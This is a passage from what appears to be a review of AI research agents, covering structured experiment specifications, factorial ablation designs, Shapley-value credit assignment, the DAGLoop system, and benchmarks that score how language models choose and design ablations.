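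Another version of the experiment gives direct evidence on whether structure helps. Opus 5 attempted the reproductions from the raw code, with no instructions to produce a package. The researchers then removed the result files from its working folder and gave the rest, including the edited code, scripts and logs, to a fresh Sonnet 5 session. The success rate was 81.2%, compared with 73.9% for the raw code and 93.0% for the full package. The leftover files therefore provided about two-fifths of the total gain, and the package added another 11.8 points.

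Those 11.8 points are the best available evidence that a standard format helps, but they don't measure the effect of layout alone. The leftovers and the package came from separate runs, with similar resources but different instructions. In the package run, agents had to record each ambiguity and how they resolved it, a reviewer challenged their decisions, and someone tested the launchers from a clean start. A format that requires an agent to state how a score is calculated may help mainly because the agent then has to find out. Wang and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reorganising identical outputs.

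Another test compared the package with the output of VERITAS, a reproduction tool that produces patched code and a log of its fixes. The test used 45 problems from CORE-Bench, a benchmark for rerunning published code from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 with the raw code, 31 with the VERITAS output and 33 with the package. The gap between the two tools is small, but the package also halved the typical working time relative to raw code.

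### Taking away a team's shared record

Agents can also build a common record as they work. In the system that Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe, nine agents share the current best program, a log of every experiment, a forum and lists of dead ends. They propose changes, criticise one another's proposals, and form teams around promising directions. The researchers tested what happened without some of these features on three biomedical prediction tasks and on the training of a small language model:

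| Task and measure | Full system | No feedback | No feedback or shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether drugs block a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to plasma proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (bits per byte; lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

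Agents that lost both the shared record and feedback did worse on all four tasks, and their score for cell communication fell by more than half. Gao and colleagues suggest that isolated agents duplicate work or settle on incompatible solutions. Because both were removed together, the drop can't be attributed to losing the record alone.

The last two columns give a rough idea of the record's effect, but only for agents that already lack feedback, because no version removed the record and kept the feedback. Without the record, these agents did much worse on the cell task and slightly worse on the language model task, but better on the two drug tasks. Perhaps a shared record that the agents can't discuss draws them all towards the same ideas. But the table has one score per version and no estimate of noise, so the pattern may be due to chance.

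A separate experiment on the language-model task suggests that a list of failures is not enough by itself for an agent to find improvements. Gao and colleagues gave their team and a single agent running Karpathy's autoresearch the same well-tuned program and the same file of known dead ends. The team made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, though one of the seven only re-measured the starting score. The single agent made none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its first improvement. Like the kernel agent, it had a record of what others had tried but still needed a new idea.

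### No direct test on ablations

None of these experiments measures whether a structured description leads to better ablations. Wang and colleagues drew their tasks from each paper's main results and deliberately left out stand-alone ablations. Agents succeed in their test by following a procedure faithfully. An agent that reproduces an experiment reliably has a sound baseline, but it may still build the variants badly, for example by changing more than the intended component.

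Benchmarks that assess ablations have not compared structured and unstructured descriptions of a method. Abramovich and Chechik gave their planning agents a paper's title, abstract and text up to the method section, with no structured specification for comparison. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, scored the ablations that seven models designed for 300 papers. The researchers varied whether the models could search the web and whether they followed a staged workflow, but not how the method was presented to them.

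Other projects have built parts that such a test could use. *NanoResearch* (2026) includes a reusable instruction for an agent to list a method's claimed components, plan how to remove, replace or simplify each one, and keep the data, training schedule and metrics fixed. *XScientist* (2026) uses the Agent-Native Research Artifact to pass failed experiments and ablations from one agent to the next. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds something the artifact lacked, an executable check of whether the evidence supports its claims.

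No published study seems to have directly tested whether structured descriptions help agents reproduce and extend experiments. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same facts about an experiment, one group in ordinary prose and the other in a structured specification. It would then count how many of their variants changed only the intended component, and how often their conclusions matched those of a careful human study. A third group, given fewer facts, would show how much the information itself helped.

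## Turning a description into a list of experiments

Once a specification names the removable components, a program can list the variants, but there are soon too many to run. Ten components that can each be present or absent allow 10 single removals, 45 removals of a pair and 1,024 combinations in total. With five seeds per combination and one hour per run on one machine, the baseline and the single removals take 55 hours, while the complete set of 5,120 runs takes seven months. Most researchers therefore remove one component at a time. This works well if each component contributes the same amount whatever else is present, but it can mislead badly if components depend on one another.

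### Losses that add up to more than the gain

Suppose that a method has three components, A, B and C, and scores 70 without any of them. The score rises by 6 if A and B are both present, and by 1 if C is present. A might be a new way of representing the data, and B a loss term that only works on that representation. The eight possible versions score as follows:

| Components present | Score |
|---|---|
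| None | 70 |
| A | 70 |
| B | 70 |
| C | 71 |
| A and B | 76 |
| A and C | 71 |
| B and C | 71 |
| A, B and C | 77 |

Removing component A alone from the full method lowers the score by 6 points, removing B alone lowers it by 6, and removing C alone lowers it by 1. These losses sum to 13, although the three components together raise the score by only 7. Each measurement is correct, but removing either A or B loses the same 6 points, so the sum counts them twice.

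Adding each part alone to the bare method raises the score by 0, 0 and 1 points. A researcher who kept only the parts that helped by themselves would drop A and B and finish with a score of 71.

This is an *interaction*, meaning a component's effect depends on which other components are present. A adds 6 points with B and none without it, so "the effect of A" is defined only for a specified set of other components.

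### Full and fractional factorial designs

A *full factorial design* runs every combination, as in the table above. A component's *main effect* is the average score of the versions with it minus the average score of the versions without it. The four versions with A average 73.5 and the four without it average 70.5, so A's main effect is 3. B's is also 3, and C's is 1. The interaction between A and B is half the difference between A's effect with B (6) and its effect without B (0), which is 3.

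A *fractional factorial design* runs only a chosen subset of the possible combinations, so some effects become *aliased*, meaning those runs can't separate them. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) explains the smallest case, three components in four runs, where one component's main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two.

In the worked example, one such half consists of the full method and the three versions with only one component. The two versions with C score 77 and 71, and the two without it score 70 each, so C appears to add 4 points. Its real effect is 1 point, and the other 3 come from the interaction between A and B. The remaining four versions are just as misleading. Those with C average 71 and those without it average 73, so C appears to lower the score by 2 points.

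Larger fractions avoid this confusion. Statisticians grade fractions by *resolution*, and *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, part of NIST's statistics handbook, explains the common grades. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with interactions between two components. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with those interactions, but the interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution V, the interactions are no longer aliased with one another either. For ten components, NIST lists a resolution III design with 16 runs, resolution IV designs with 32 and 64 runs, and a resolution V design with 128.

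The 32-run design in *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* covers all 32 combinations of five components and uses a rule to determine whether each of the other five is present. For example, component 6 is present when one or three of components 1, 2 and 3 are present. Each main effect compares the 16 runs that include a component with the 16 that omit it, and no two-component interaction distorts this comparison.

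The same 32 runs can't separate the 45 possible pairs. Under the rules, the pairs fall into 21 groups, twenty with two pairs each and one with five, and the runs measure only the combined interaction of each group. If A and B from the example were components 3 and 4, their main effects would be correctly estimated at 3 each. The runs would also detect the interaction, but couldn't show whether it came from components 3 and 4 or from 6 and 7. The large main effects of 3 and 4 would make them the likelier pair, and a few extra runs could settle it. According to the same tables, 64 runs isolate 33 of the 45 pairs, and 128 runs isolate all of them. *Creating clear designs* also gives 128 runs for nine to eleven components, and notes that designs of this kind often require too many runs to be practical.

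All these designs rely on interactions among three or more components being small. In the 32-run design, the main effect of component 6 is aliased with the three-way interaction of components 1, 2 and 3, so a gain that required all three would distort the estimate for component 6.

The 32-run design also reduces the effect of noise, because every run contributes to all ten estimates. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, a main effect from 32 runs has a standard error of about 0.35σ. Removing one component at a time, with five seeds per version, takes 55 runs and gives each effect a standard error of 0.63σ. Matching the factorial design's precision this way would take 16 seeds per version, or 176 runs.

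But a main effect averages over versions that typically lack about half the components, while readers of a paper usually want to know what the finished method would lose without a particular component. Some of those versions may not run. For example, a standard 32-run design that ignored the link between the image classifier's side loss and side output would include the loss without the output in eight runs.

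In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions meant to help a coding agent write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes. The additions were a search tool for the documentation, a short cheat sheet, a format checker that the agent could call, and a rule that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file. They chose a factorial design because removing one addition at a time might miss those that help only in combination. Their fractional design, of resolution IV, used eight versions of the agent: one with no additions, six with a different pair each, and one with all four.

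On 17 tasks, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main effects of the other additions were no larger than 0.011, which is within the variation between runs. The agent with all four additions scored 0.885, below the unmodified agent's 0.910. On ten harder tasks, three versions without the search tool scored between 0.768 and 0.783, compared with 0.720 for the unmodified agent, mainly because they avoided a few complete failures. The design could not fully separate the effects of the format checker and the finishing rule, because both run the same check.

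### Sharing the credit

Another way to divide a gain is to switch the components on one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. The credits sum to the total gain, but they depend on the order. In the order A, B, C, the credits are 0, 6 and 1 points. If B comes before A, the 6 points go to A and B gets none.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging a component's credit over every possible order. Three components have six possible orders. A comes after B in three of them, adding 6 points each time, and adds nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 18 / 6 = 3. B's is also 3. C adds 1 point in every order, so its value is 1, and the three values sum to the real gain of 7. *Concorde* (2025) uses Shapley values to find which parts of a processor's design account for a difference in speed.

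The general formula for component i of n is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where f is the score and the sum runs over every set S of the other components. The second bracket is the marginal effect of adding i to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley values equal the main effects here, but not always. If a six-point gain required three components together, each would have a Shapley value of 2 and a main effect of 1.5, so the main effects would sum to 4.5 points instead of six.

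*HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to the settings of a learning algorithm, and defines an ablation over all subsets of settings to capture interactions. Exact values for ten components require all 1,024 scores. Researchers can instead estimate these values from a random sample of orders, but each order can add up to nine new versions to the list.

### Redundant components

If either A or B in the example were enough for the six points, and having both added nothing more, the full method would still score 77. Removing only A or only B would leave the score unchanged. A researcher who tested only single removals could conclude that neither matters, delete both, and lose six points.

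| Measure (for A, B and C) | A and B both needed | Either A or B suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the full method | 6, 6, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Gain when added alone | 0, 0, 1 | 6, 6, 1 |
| Shapley value | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |

The Shapley values are the same whether either part suffices or both are necessary, but the two cases call for opposite decisions. Deleting one part simplifies the method without reducing the gain if either suffices, but loses the whole gain if both are necessary. A Shapley value divides credit fairly and doesn't predict what happens when someone removes the part. The interaction distinguishes the cases because it is +3 when both parts are necessary and −3 when either suffices.

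Comparing the sum of the losses from single removals with the full method's total gain over the bare method can suggest whether components interact. For ten components, this takes only twelve versions: the full method, the bare method and the ten single removals. If the losses sum to more than the total gain (13 against 7, for example), some components probably need each other. If they sum to less (1 against 7), some probably overlap. A matching sum doesn't rule out interactions, since a dependent pair and a redundant pair could cancel out. A mismatch doesn't show which pair is responsible, but it does justify testing the removal of pairs.

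*ModelLens* (2026) reports an overlap between two inputs to its system, which recommends machine-learning models for a task using information such as each model's name and written description. The name and the description each helped considerably alone, but added much less once the other was present, presumably because both identify the model. Removing one input at a time did not reveal this, and the researchers noticed it when they compared those results with the Shapley values.

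### When a factorial design ignores a prerequisite

When an agent has few enough components, researchers can test every combination of them. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of instructions in the agent's prompt. One of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 100 questions that require combining several facts, and scored each answer by F1, a measure of its overlap with the correct answer.

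Removing structured reasoning from the complete agent lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.142, but adding it to an agent that had only tools also lowered the score, from 0.284 to 0.217. Structured reasoning would therefore have seemed valuable in a study that only removed single components and harmful in one that only added them. Its Shapley value was slightly positive, at 0.028.

The reversal may be partly noise, because the 32 scores came from one seed. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds, and the harm from adding structured reasoning to tools shrank to 0.018, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36). A statistical model that gave each component a fixed effect also predicted left-out combinations better than one with an extra term for each pair. But tool use explains most of the variation in the scores, so a model can predict well just by estimating that one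 effect accurately.

Tool use dominated the results partly because its instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer. The 16 versions without those instructions scored at most 0.099, so half the experiment tested planning, memory and the other components in an agent that could barely answer questions. If the specification had listed the submission command as a prerequisite, every version could have included it, and the experiment would have measured the effect of tools separately from the effect of being able to submit an answer.

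### How DAGLoop chooses its comparisons

*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses such prerequisites to decide which comparisons to run. The system tries to improve an existing program by proposing a new method, splitting it into design decisions, testing them and revising the method according to the results. It builds up from the original program, whereas an ordinary ablation removes parts from a finished method. If A, B and C in the worked example are design decisions, the original program is the version that scores 70.

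A language model begins by writing a short specification for each decision, with four entries:

- The *rationale* is the reason the decision should help. For B, the new loss term makes use of the representation that A provides.
- The *expected effect* is the change that should follow, such as a higher score.
- The *required conditions* are whatever must already be in place. B requires A.
- The *test* consists of the code change, the procedure for running it, the quantity to measure and the rule for judging the result.

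The system fixes these entries before it runs the test.

DAGLoop then turns the required conditions into a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each decision to any decision that needs it. Here an arrow runs from A to B, and C has no arrows. If a fourth decision needed B, the graph would show that it also needed A. A program rejects graphs with missing prerequisites or circular dependencies, and a second language-model agent reviews whether the proposed tests make sense.

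For each decision, the system builds two programs. The *control* is the original program plus everything the decision requires, and the *treatment* is the control plus the decision itself. If K is the set of decisions in the control, the marginal effect of decision i is

δ(i | K) = f(K ∪ {i}) − f(K).

The control for B contains A, so B's effect is 76 − 70 = 6. C has no dependencies, so DAGLoop tests it against the original program and finds an effect of 71 − 70 = 1.

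The control needs its own measurement. Suppose someone knows only that the original program scores 70 and that A and B together score 76. If A alone scores 70, B adds 6 points, but if A alone scores 80, B lowers the score by 4. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the scores of the original and the complete method don't determine whether a given decision helped.

A adds nothing to the score on its own, so a test based on score would reject it, and B would lose the decision it depends on. DAGLoop therefore uses two kinds of test. A *performance test* requires the score to improve by more than a threshold set in advance. A *property check* requires only that a decision supply what later ones need, so A can pass without improving the score if, for example, its representation has the form that B's loss term needs.

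Sometimes two decisions depend on each other. Dependency arrows between them would form a cycle, so the planner merges them into one component and tests them together. If A and B depended on each other, the joint test would compare 76 with 70, giving a 6-point difference for the pair but not how much each contributed.

If a test fails because the code crashed, the agent debugs the code. If the code ran properly but the expected effect did not appear, the agent reconsiders the expectation or the design. The standard settings allow six attempts per component and three revisions of the whole method. Once every component has a version that passed, DAGLoop assembles these versions into a program and runs the task's official evaluator on it. The new program replaces the best one so far only if it scores higher.

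In the worked example, this procedure needs five versions (the original, A, A with B, C, and all three) instead of all eight combinations. For ten decisions, it needs at most 21 versions (ten controls, ten treatments and one complete program) instead of 1,024, not counting retries and repeated seeds.

The saving depends on the planner drawing the right graph. If it overlooked the arrow from A to B and gave both decisions performance tests, DAGLoop would compare each with the original program, find no gain from either, and reject the two decisions that matter most. If instead either A or B were enough on its own, each would gain 6 points over the original and both would pass. The assembled program would score 77, comfortably above 70, but would contain a part it didn't need. DAGLoop doesn't routinely test the finished program with a part removed, so an ordinary single-removal test would still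 be worth running at the end.

### A recorded chain

One of the tasks on which Wang and colleagues tested DAGLoop concerns splay trees, data structures that rearrange themselves through steps called rotations. The goal is to find a sequence of operations that forces as many rotations as possible. DAGLoop's records show three components:

| Component | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting sequence | Performance | 48,656 rotations | 67,008 rotations |
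| Copy of the simulator | Property | n/a | 0 failed checks |
| Local search for improvements | Performance | 67,008 rotations | 69,847 rotations |
| All three together | Joint | 48,656 rotations | 69,847 rotations |

The simulator copy adds no rotations by itself, so it would look useless in a table of single additions. The record instead lists it as a prerequisite that passed, and credits the local search with the 2,839 rotations it added to the new sequence. The gains from the new sequence and the local search sum exactly to the joint gain of 21,191, but this doesn't further confirm them, because each step started from the score at which the previous one ended.

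A component can pass a property check and have a large effect that goes unmeasured. In a task to speed up matching rows between two database tables, the original program took 75.8 seconds. DAGLoop recorded a new index as a property check, with no timing. The next component, a faster way of looking up rows in batches, cut the time from 0.030 seconds to 0.019. If these timings cover the same work, the index produced almost all of the improvement. Measuring the score alongside every property check would capture such effects with little extra effort.

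### What the benchmark measured

The main evaluation used the benchmark from *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 36 tasks gives the agent a working but deliberately poor program to improve. The tasks range from sorting numbers faster to training language models. Scores run from 0 for no improvement to 1, and matching an expert's solution earns 0.5 on some tasks and 1 on others.

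Wang and colleagues compared DAGLoop with Terminus-2, a general-purpose agent, running both on the language model GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. DAGLoop averaged 0.6459 and Terminus-2 0.5831. DAGLoop won on 19 tasks, tied on 7 and lost on 10. It lost on the splay-tree task, scoring 0.565 against 0.584, so a well-documented chain of tests didn't guarantee a better final program.

Two tasks account for about 77% of the difference in averages. DAGLoop scored 1 and Terminus-2 scored 0 on fine-tuning an image generator, and they scored 0.738 and 0.001 on serving a language model to online users. Over the remaining 34 tasks, DAGLoop's average lead is only about 0.015. The count of wins is not decisive either, because if each of the 29 tasks without a tie were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 would occur about 14% of the time.

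The comparison may also favour DAGLoop because its figure for each task is one selected result, while the Terminus-2 figure is the mean of two runs. DAGLoop's method legitimately includes keeping the best complete program it finds, but selecting among separate runs would give it a further advantage, which can be large. When Xu and colleagues ran GLM-5, an earlier model, three times on each task, it averaged 0.43 over all runs and 0.55 counting only the best run for each task. The 0.12 difference is nearly twice DAGLoop's lead. AutoLab's time limits were off for both agents, so the agents may also have used different amounts of computing.

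DAGLoop's advantage was broader in weaker settings. With GLM-5.2's reasoning switched off, it averaged 0.5485 against 0.4266, and it won on 28 tasks, tied on 1 and lost on 7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also without reasoning, the averages were 0.5340 and 0.4202. The same caveat about selected results applies, but two unusual tasks can't explain a lead on 28. Perhaps writing out conditions and tests partly replaces the planning a model would otherwise do in its reasoning.

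Even a fair and decisive win would not show that the dependency graph was responsible, because DAGLoop also differs from Terminus-2 in its literature search, reviewing agent, structured memory and retry rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures the complete workflow. Their component ablations examine the programs that DAGLoop wrote, not DAGLoop itself, and the appendices include no version of the system without the graph. A direct test would remove the graph, keep everything else, and compare each decision with the original program regardless of the decision's prerequisites. Such tests are feasible. *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an agent that runs ablations on biology software, reports that removing the agent's separation of planning from execution lowered its success rate from 88.9% to 65.4%.

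## How well language models choose which ablations to run

Factorial designs and dependency graphs help decide which combinations of components to test, but choosing the components is a separate skill. A script can list thousands of valid variants of a training program, but most would waste compute because their results wouldn't affect anyone's conclusions. Changing the batch size from 128 to 120 is one example. A useful ablation has at least one possible result that would count against a claim.

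*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests for research agents, includes a task in which the agent receives a draft results table for a vision-language model with three added modules. The baseline scores 61.2, adding module A raises this to 66.2, A and B together reach 67.2, and all three reach 67.7. The draft's intended conclusion is that A provides the largest gain and that B and C add smaller ones. Four of the eight possible combinations are missing. The most valuable is probably B and C without A, because if that version scored 67, the finished method would barely need A. Running A and C without B would only refine the credit given to C. In another task, the agent searches 150 experiment logs for missing ablations and has to decide whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking.

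### Designing an ablation of a named component

*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for designing ablations. It has 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Experts summarized each paper's background, method and main results, leaving out everything about ablations. A model receives the summary and the name of one component, then designs an ablation of that component in at most 300 words. Because the benchmark supplies the component, it tests how well models design ablations more than how well they choose them.

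Experts rated 100 designs from each of 18 models on three scales from 1 to 5. *Importance* is how much the study would reveal about the component's role, *faithfulness* is whether the design fits the paper's experimental setup, and *soundness* is whether it is coherent and clear enough for a researcher to carry out. The experts scored each design before seeing the paper's own ablation, so that they wouldn't mark down a reasonable but different idea, and could then adjust their scores. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the designs. The table gives the human ratings, with GPT-4.1-mini's in brackets, for designs by human experts and by the models with the highest and lowest average human ratings.

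| Designer | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 (4.82) | 4.93 (4.84) | 4.83 (4.33) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.23 (4.80) | 4.00 (4.85) | 4.11 (4.39) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.27 (4.68) | 3.08 (4.45) | 3.49 (4.03) |

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the experts on importance and was furthest behind on faithfulness. Given a component, it usually identified what was worth finding out, but it was worse at specifying an experiment that fitted the rest of the paper. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 poor designs by GPT-4o and found that common errors included contradicting the paper's baseline, leaving steps too vague to reproduce and ablating only part of the component.

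Short comments from an expert seemed to help. When GPT-4o received up to 50 words of feedback on designs that had failed, its average faithfulness score rose from 2.1 to 4.2 and its average soundness score rose from 2.0 to 4.6. Some of that gain is probably not due to the feedback. The researchers picked these designs because they had scored badly, so a second attempt without feedback, which they did not test, would probably have scored higher too.

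The automatic grader scored the best model and the experts almost the same, although human raters saw a clear gap. It also gave all 18 models between 4.63 and 4.83 for importance, while the human ratings ranged from 3.27 to 4.26. Zhao and colleagues tried other graders and prompts on the same 1,800 designs. Showing the grader the authors' ablation and asking it to reason before scoring both improved its agreement with the human raters, but not enough to make it reliable.

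### Choosing the component too

In AblationBench, a benchmark by Abramovich and Chechik, the model itself has to choose which components to ablate. An automatic judge checks whether each proposal matches one that a person made, which is simpler than rating the proposal's quality.

In the author task, a model reads a published paper up to the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations. The answer key is the 230 ablations that the authors ran across 83 papers. A match must target the same component and make a compatible change. For example, a proposal to "remove the layer or replace it with a simpler one" matches if the authors removed the layer, but a proposal to remove the layer doesn't match if they only replaced it. Several language models vote on each match. The two lists are shuffled and unlabelled so that the models can't favour the authors' list. Their agreement with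 human annotators is 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Precision* is the share of proposals that match, and *recall* is the share of the authors' ablations that the proposals cover. Suppose the authors of the image classifier with the blur filter removed the filter, the side output and the side loss in turn. A model proposes removing the filter, removing the side loss, and changing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. Two of its five proposals match, so its precision is 0.40, and they cover two of the three ablations, so its recall is 0.67. The *F1 score* combines the two as

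F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.50 here. If the model had stopped after its first two proposals, its precision would have been 1 and its F1 0.80.

The reviewer task uses 350 ICLR submissions whose reviewers asked for specific missing ablations. The model reads the whole submission and proposes two more ablations, and the judge compares them with the reviewers' requests. Reviews are often vague, and the judge's agreement with human annotators is lower on this task, at 0.57.

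The latest version of the benchmark gives these F1 scores for five models. Each model worked either from a single prompt containing the whole paper or as an agent:

| Model | Author task: prompt | Author task: agent | Reviewer task: prompt | Reviewer task: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
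| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Abramovich and Chechik report that the best system identified 45% of the original ablations. This is the average of two results for GPT-5.4, which, from a single prompt, found 52% of the ablations that authors had run and 37% of those that reviewers had requested.

### The comparison with people

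Abramovich and Chechik also gave the author task to doctoral students in machine learning. Each student chose an unfamiliar paper in their own area and was told to spend at least an hour on it without AI tools. The students' average F1 over ten papers was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the best model tested on the same papers.

Most of the gap between the students and the model is in precision, where the students scored 0.62 and the model 0.36. Recall was closer, at 0.77 for the students and 0.63 for the model. The students could stop when they ran out of good ideas, but models tended to propose the maximum of five ablations regardless of the paper. They proposed five even for a paper with only one ablation in its answer key. A typical paper has three, so a model that always proposes five will usually have at least two that match nothing. Models might close much of the gap by judging better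 when to stop.

The students' score also excludes five of the original 15 responses because the participants misunderstood the task or the paper, or left placeholder text in the form. Excluding them is reasonable for estimating what a competent researcher can do, but if all five had counted as zero, the human average would have been 0.43, about the same as the model's.

It isn't clear which model the students beat. A February 2026 version of the paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the later version names Qwen 3.5 with the same scores. Neither model is GPT-5.4, which now leads the benchmark, though by only 0.03 over Qwen 3.5 on the full author task.

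### Why agents did no better than a single prompt

Models generally scored lower as agents than when answering a single prompt, but the size of the difference depended on the model. GPT-5.4 did equally well both ways. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half their score on the author task when they worked as agents. They had chosen ablations well enough from a single prompt, so they probably had trouble using the agent's tools rather than judging ablations. They lost far less on the reviewer task, which supplied each paper as converted text instead of LaTeX source files.

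Even an agent that uses its tools well has little to gain over a single prompt when planning ablations from a paper. An agent's main advantage is that it can run experiments and respond to the results, but this task gives it nothing to run, and the single prompt already includes the paper's full text. In the February version of the study, Abramovich and Chechik found no correlation between the number of steps an agent took and the quality of its plan. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the single prompt cost less than half as much as the agent. These results apply only to planning, and an agent that could run a few variants that need little compute before choosing the rest might do better.

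### Why the rankings changed between tasks

GPT-5.4 leads both tasks, but the ranking of the other models differs between them. With a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 beat MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama on the author task but lose to them on the reviewer task. Some of this may be noise. By a rough estimate, each score on the reviewer task's 300 test papers has a standard error of about 0.02, so Llama's 0.03 lead over Qwen 3.5 could easily be due to chance. Llama's drop to last place on the author task is too large to dismiss as easily.

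Abramovich and Chechik attribute the reversal to how closely each model follows the text. Close reading helps on the author task because the model has to identify a method's actual parts. On the reviewer task, a model that reads closely can see that the authors have already tested the main components and suggest testing minor settings instead. A model that reads carelessly overlooks those tests and proposes testing the main components again, which reviewers also tend to ask about.

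One example is UniPAD, a pre-training method for self-driving cars. The more careful model listed six sets of ablations already in the UniPAD paper, including tests of masking ratios and rendering techniques, and then proposed varying the resolution of the 3D grid and the weights in the loss. Llama wrongly reported that the paper had no tests of the rendering module or the masking strategy, and proposed both. One of these proposals matched a reviewer's request and counted as a hit, partly because Llama had overlooked experiments in the paper.

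The example fits the explanation, but it comes from a close look at only ten papers. It's also unclear which model produced the UniPAD reasoning. The February version of the study attributes it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later version attributes the same text to Qwen 3.5. Until someone resolves this, the example can't explain Qwen's scores in particular.

### Does a match measure insight or convention?

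A proposed ablation that matches none in the original paper may still be a good idea. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 and found that 58 matched the original papers' ablations and another 7 were valuable. Counting those 7 raises the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%. Scoring by matches therefore misses some good ideas, but most of the 47 unmatched proposals were not valuable. The 55% is well above the model's precision of 35% on the full test, so the sample may have been easier or the check more lenient.

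The answer key also depends on what authors call their experiments. Annotators recorded an experiment only if the paper called it an "ablation", so they left out hyperparameter tuning and model comparisons without that label. For example, a 2021 paper on predicting numbers from unbalanced data introduced two smoothing techniques, and a model proposed testing each alone and both together. This is a standard ablation, but it matched nothing in the key. The key did include a sweep over the size and width of the smoothing kernel, because the authors had called it an ablation. A model can therefore lose marks for choosing a more informative experiment than the authors listed.

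However, convention and insight often lead to the same experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that reviewers ask for ablations to find out whether a paper contains a new idea or just repackages an old one. The planner in *NanoResearch* stores a note that reviewers will ask whether the proposed module causes the gain. For a model with a learned gate that weights different moments in time, the note recommends testing versions with no gate, a fixed gate and a smaller gate. The note is meant to help satisfy reviewers, but the fixed gate is also a good test of whether learning the gate helps.

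Current models most often miss ablations that replace a part of a method. In the February tests, they recovered removals more often than modifications. Both require recognising that a part matters, but a replacement also requires knowing which alternatives would make a fair comparison. For GPT-GNN, a method for pre-training networks on graphs, one model found all four removals in the paper but neither of the other two ablations, which swapped the network's architecture and varied the amount of labelled data.

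Abramovich and Chechik argue that models also find the more important ablations first. They use the order in which a paper presents its ablations as a proxy for importance, and they cite a correlation of 0.97 between recall and a score that accounts for ranking. But each additional match raises both measures, so the correlation would be high even if the models ranked their proposals poorly.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

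Some papers in the author task date from 2020, so models may have been trained on their full text. The prompt leaves out everything after a paper's method section, but a model could still recall the ablations from training. GPT-5.4 missed nearly half the authors' ablations, so it probably didn't recall them all, but partial recall could have raised its score.

For the reviewer task, Abramovich and Chechik compared submissions from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025 and found no consistent decline in recall. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 33% to 39%, while Llama 3.1's fell from 35% to 30%. Llama 3.1 came out before the 2025 submissions became public, so its decline is consistent with contamination, but it is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 is a 2026 model and could have seen both groups, so its scores are little help in detecting contamination. A better test would use papers that appeared after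 every model's training ended. The benchmark's automatic pipeline for collecting reviews should make this easy to set up for the reviewer task.

### Newer models and other yardsticks

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model with a published AblationBench score, so the benchmark's results probably understate what the strongest current models can do. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu and colleagues scored ablation plans by seven models from 0 to 5, using a rubric that can reward a plan for improving on the original paper's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.99, GPT-5.2 scored 3.60, and Grok-4 came last with 2.44. Web search lowered GPT-5.2's score to 2.93. Claude scored only 2.01 for choosing datasets, so a sensible ablation plan may still specify the wrong data. GPT-5.2 did all the grading, including of its own plans, and Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such scores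 cautiously.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) replaces the overall grade with a checklist. A language model breaks a human research plan into separate questions, such as whether the candidate plan ablates a memory module. The questions cover only what to run, not what the result would be. The checklist makes grading more concrete, but candidate plans are still graded against the human plan.

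Running the variants gives a way to judge a model's choice of ablations without relying on the ones that authors or reviewers thought of. *AblateCell*, for instance, reports 93.3% accuracy in identifying critical components. But an ablation's usefulness doesn't depend only on the size of its effect. If a paper claims that a module is essential, an ablation that finds no effect may be the most useful one to run.

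## Writing, running and prioritising the variants

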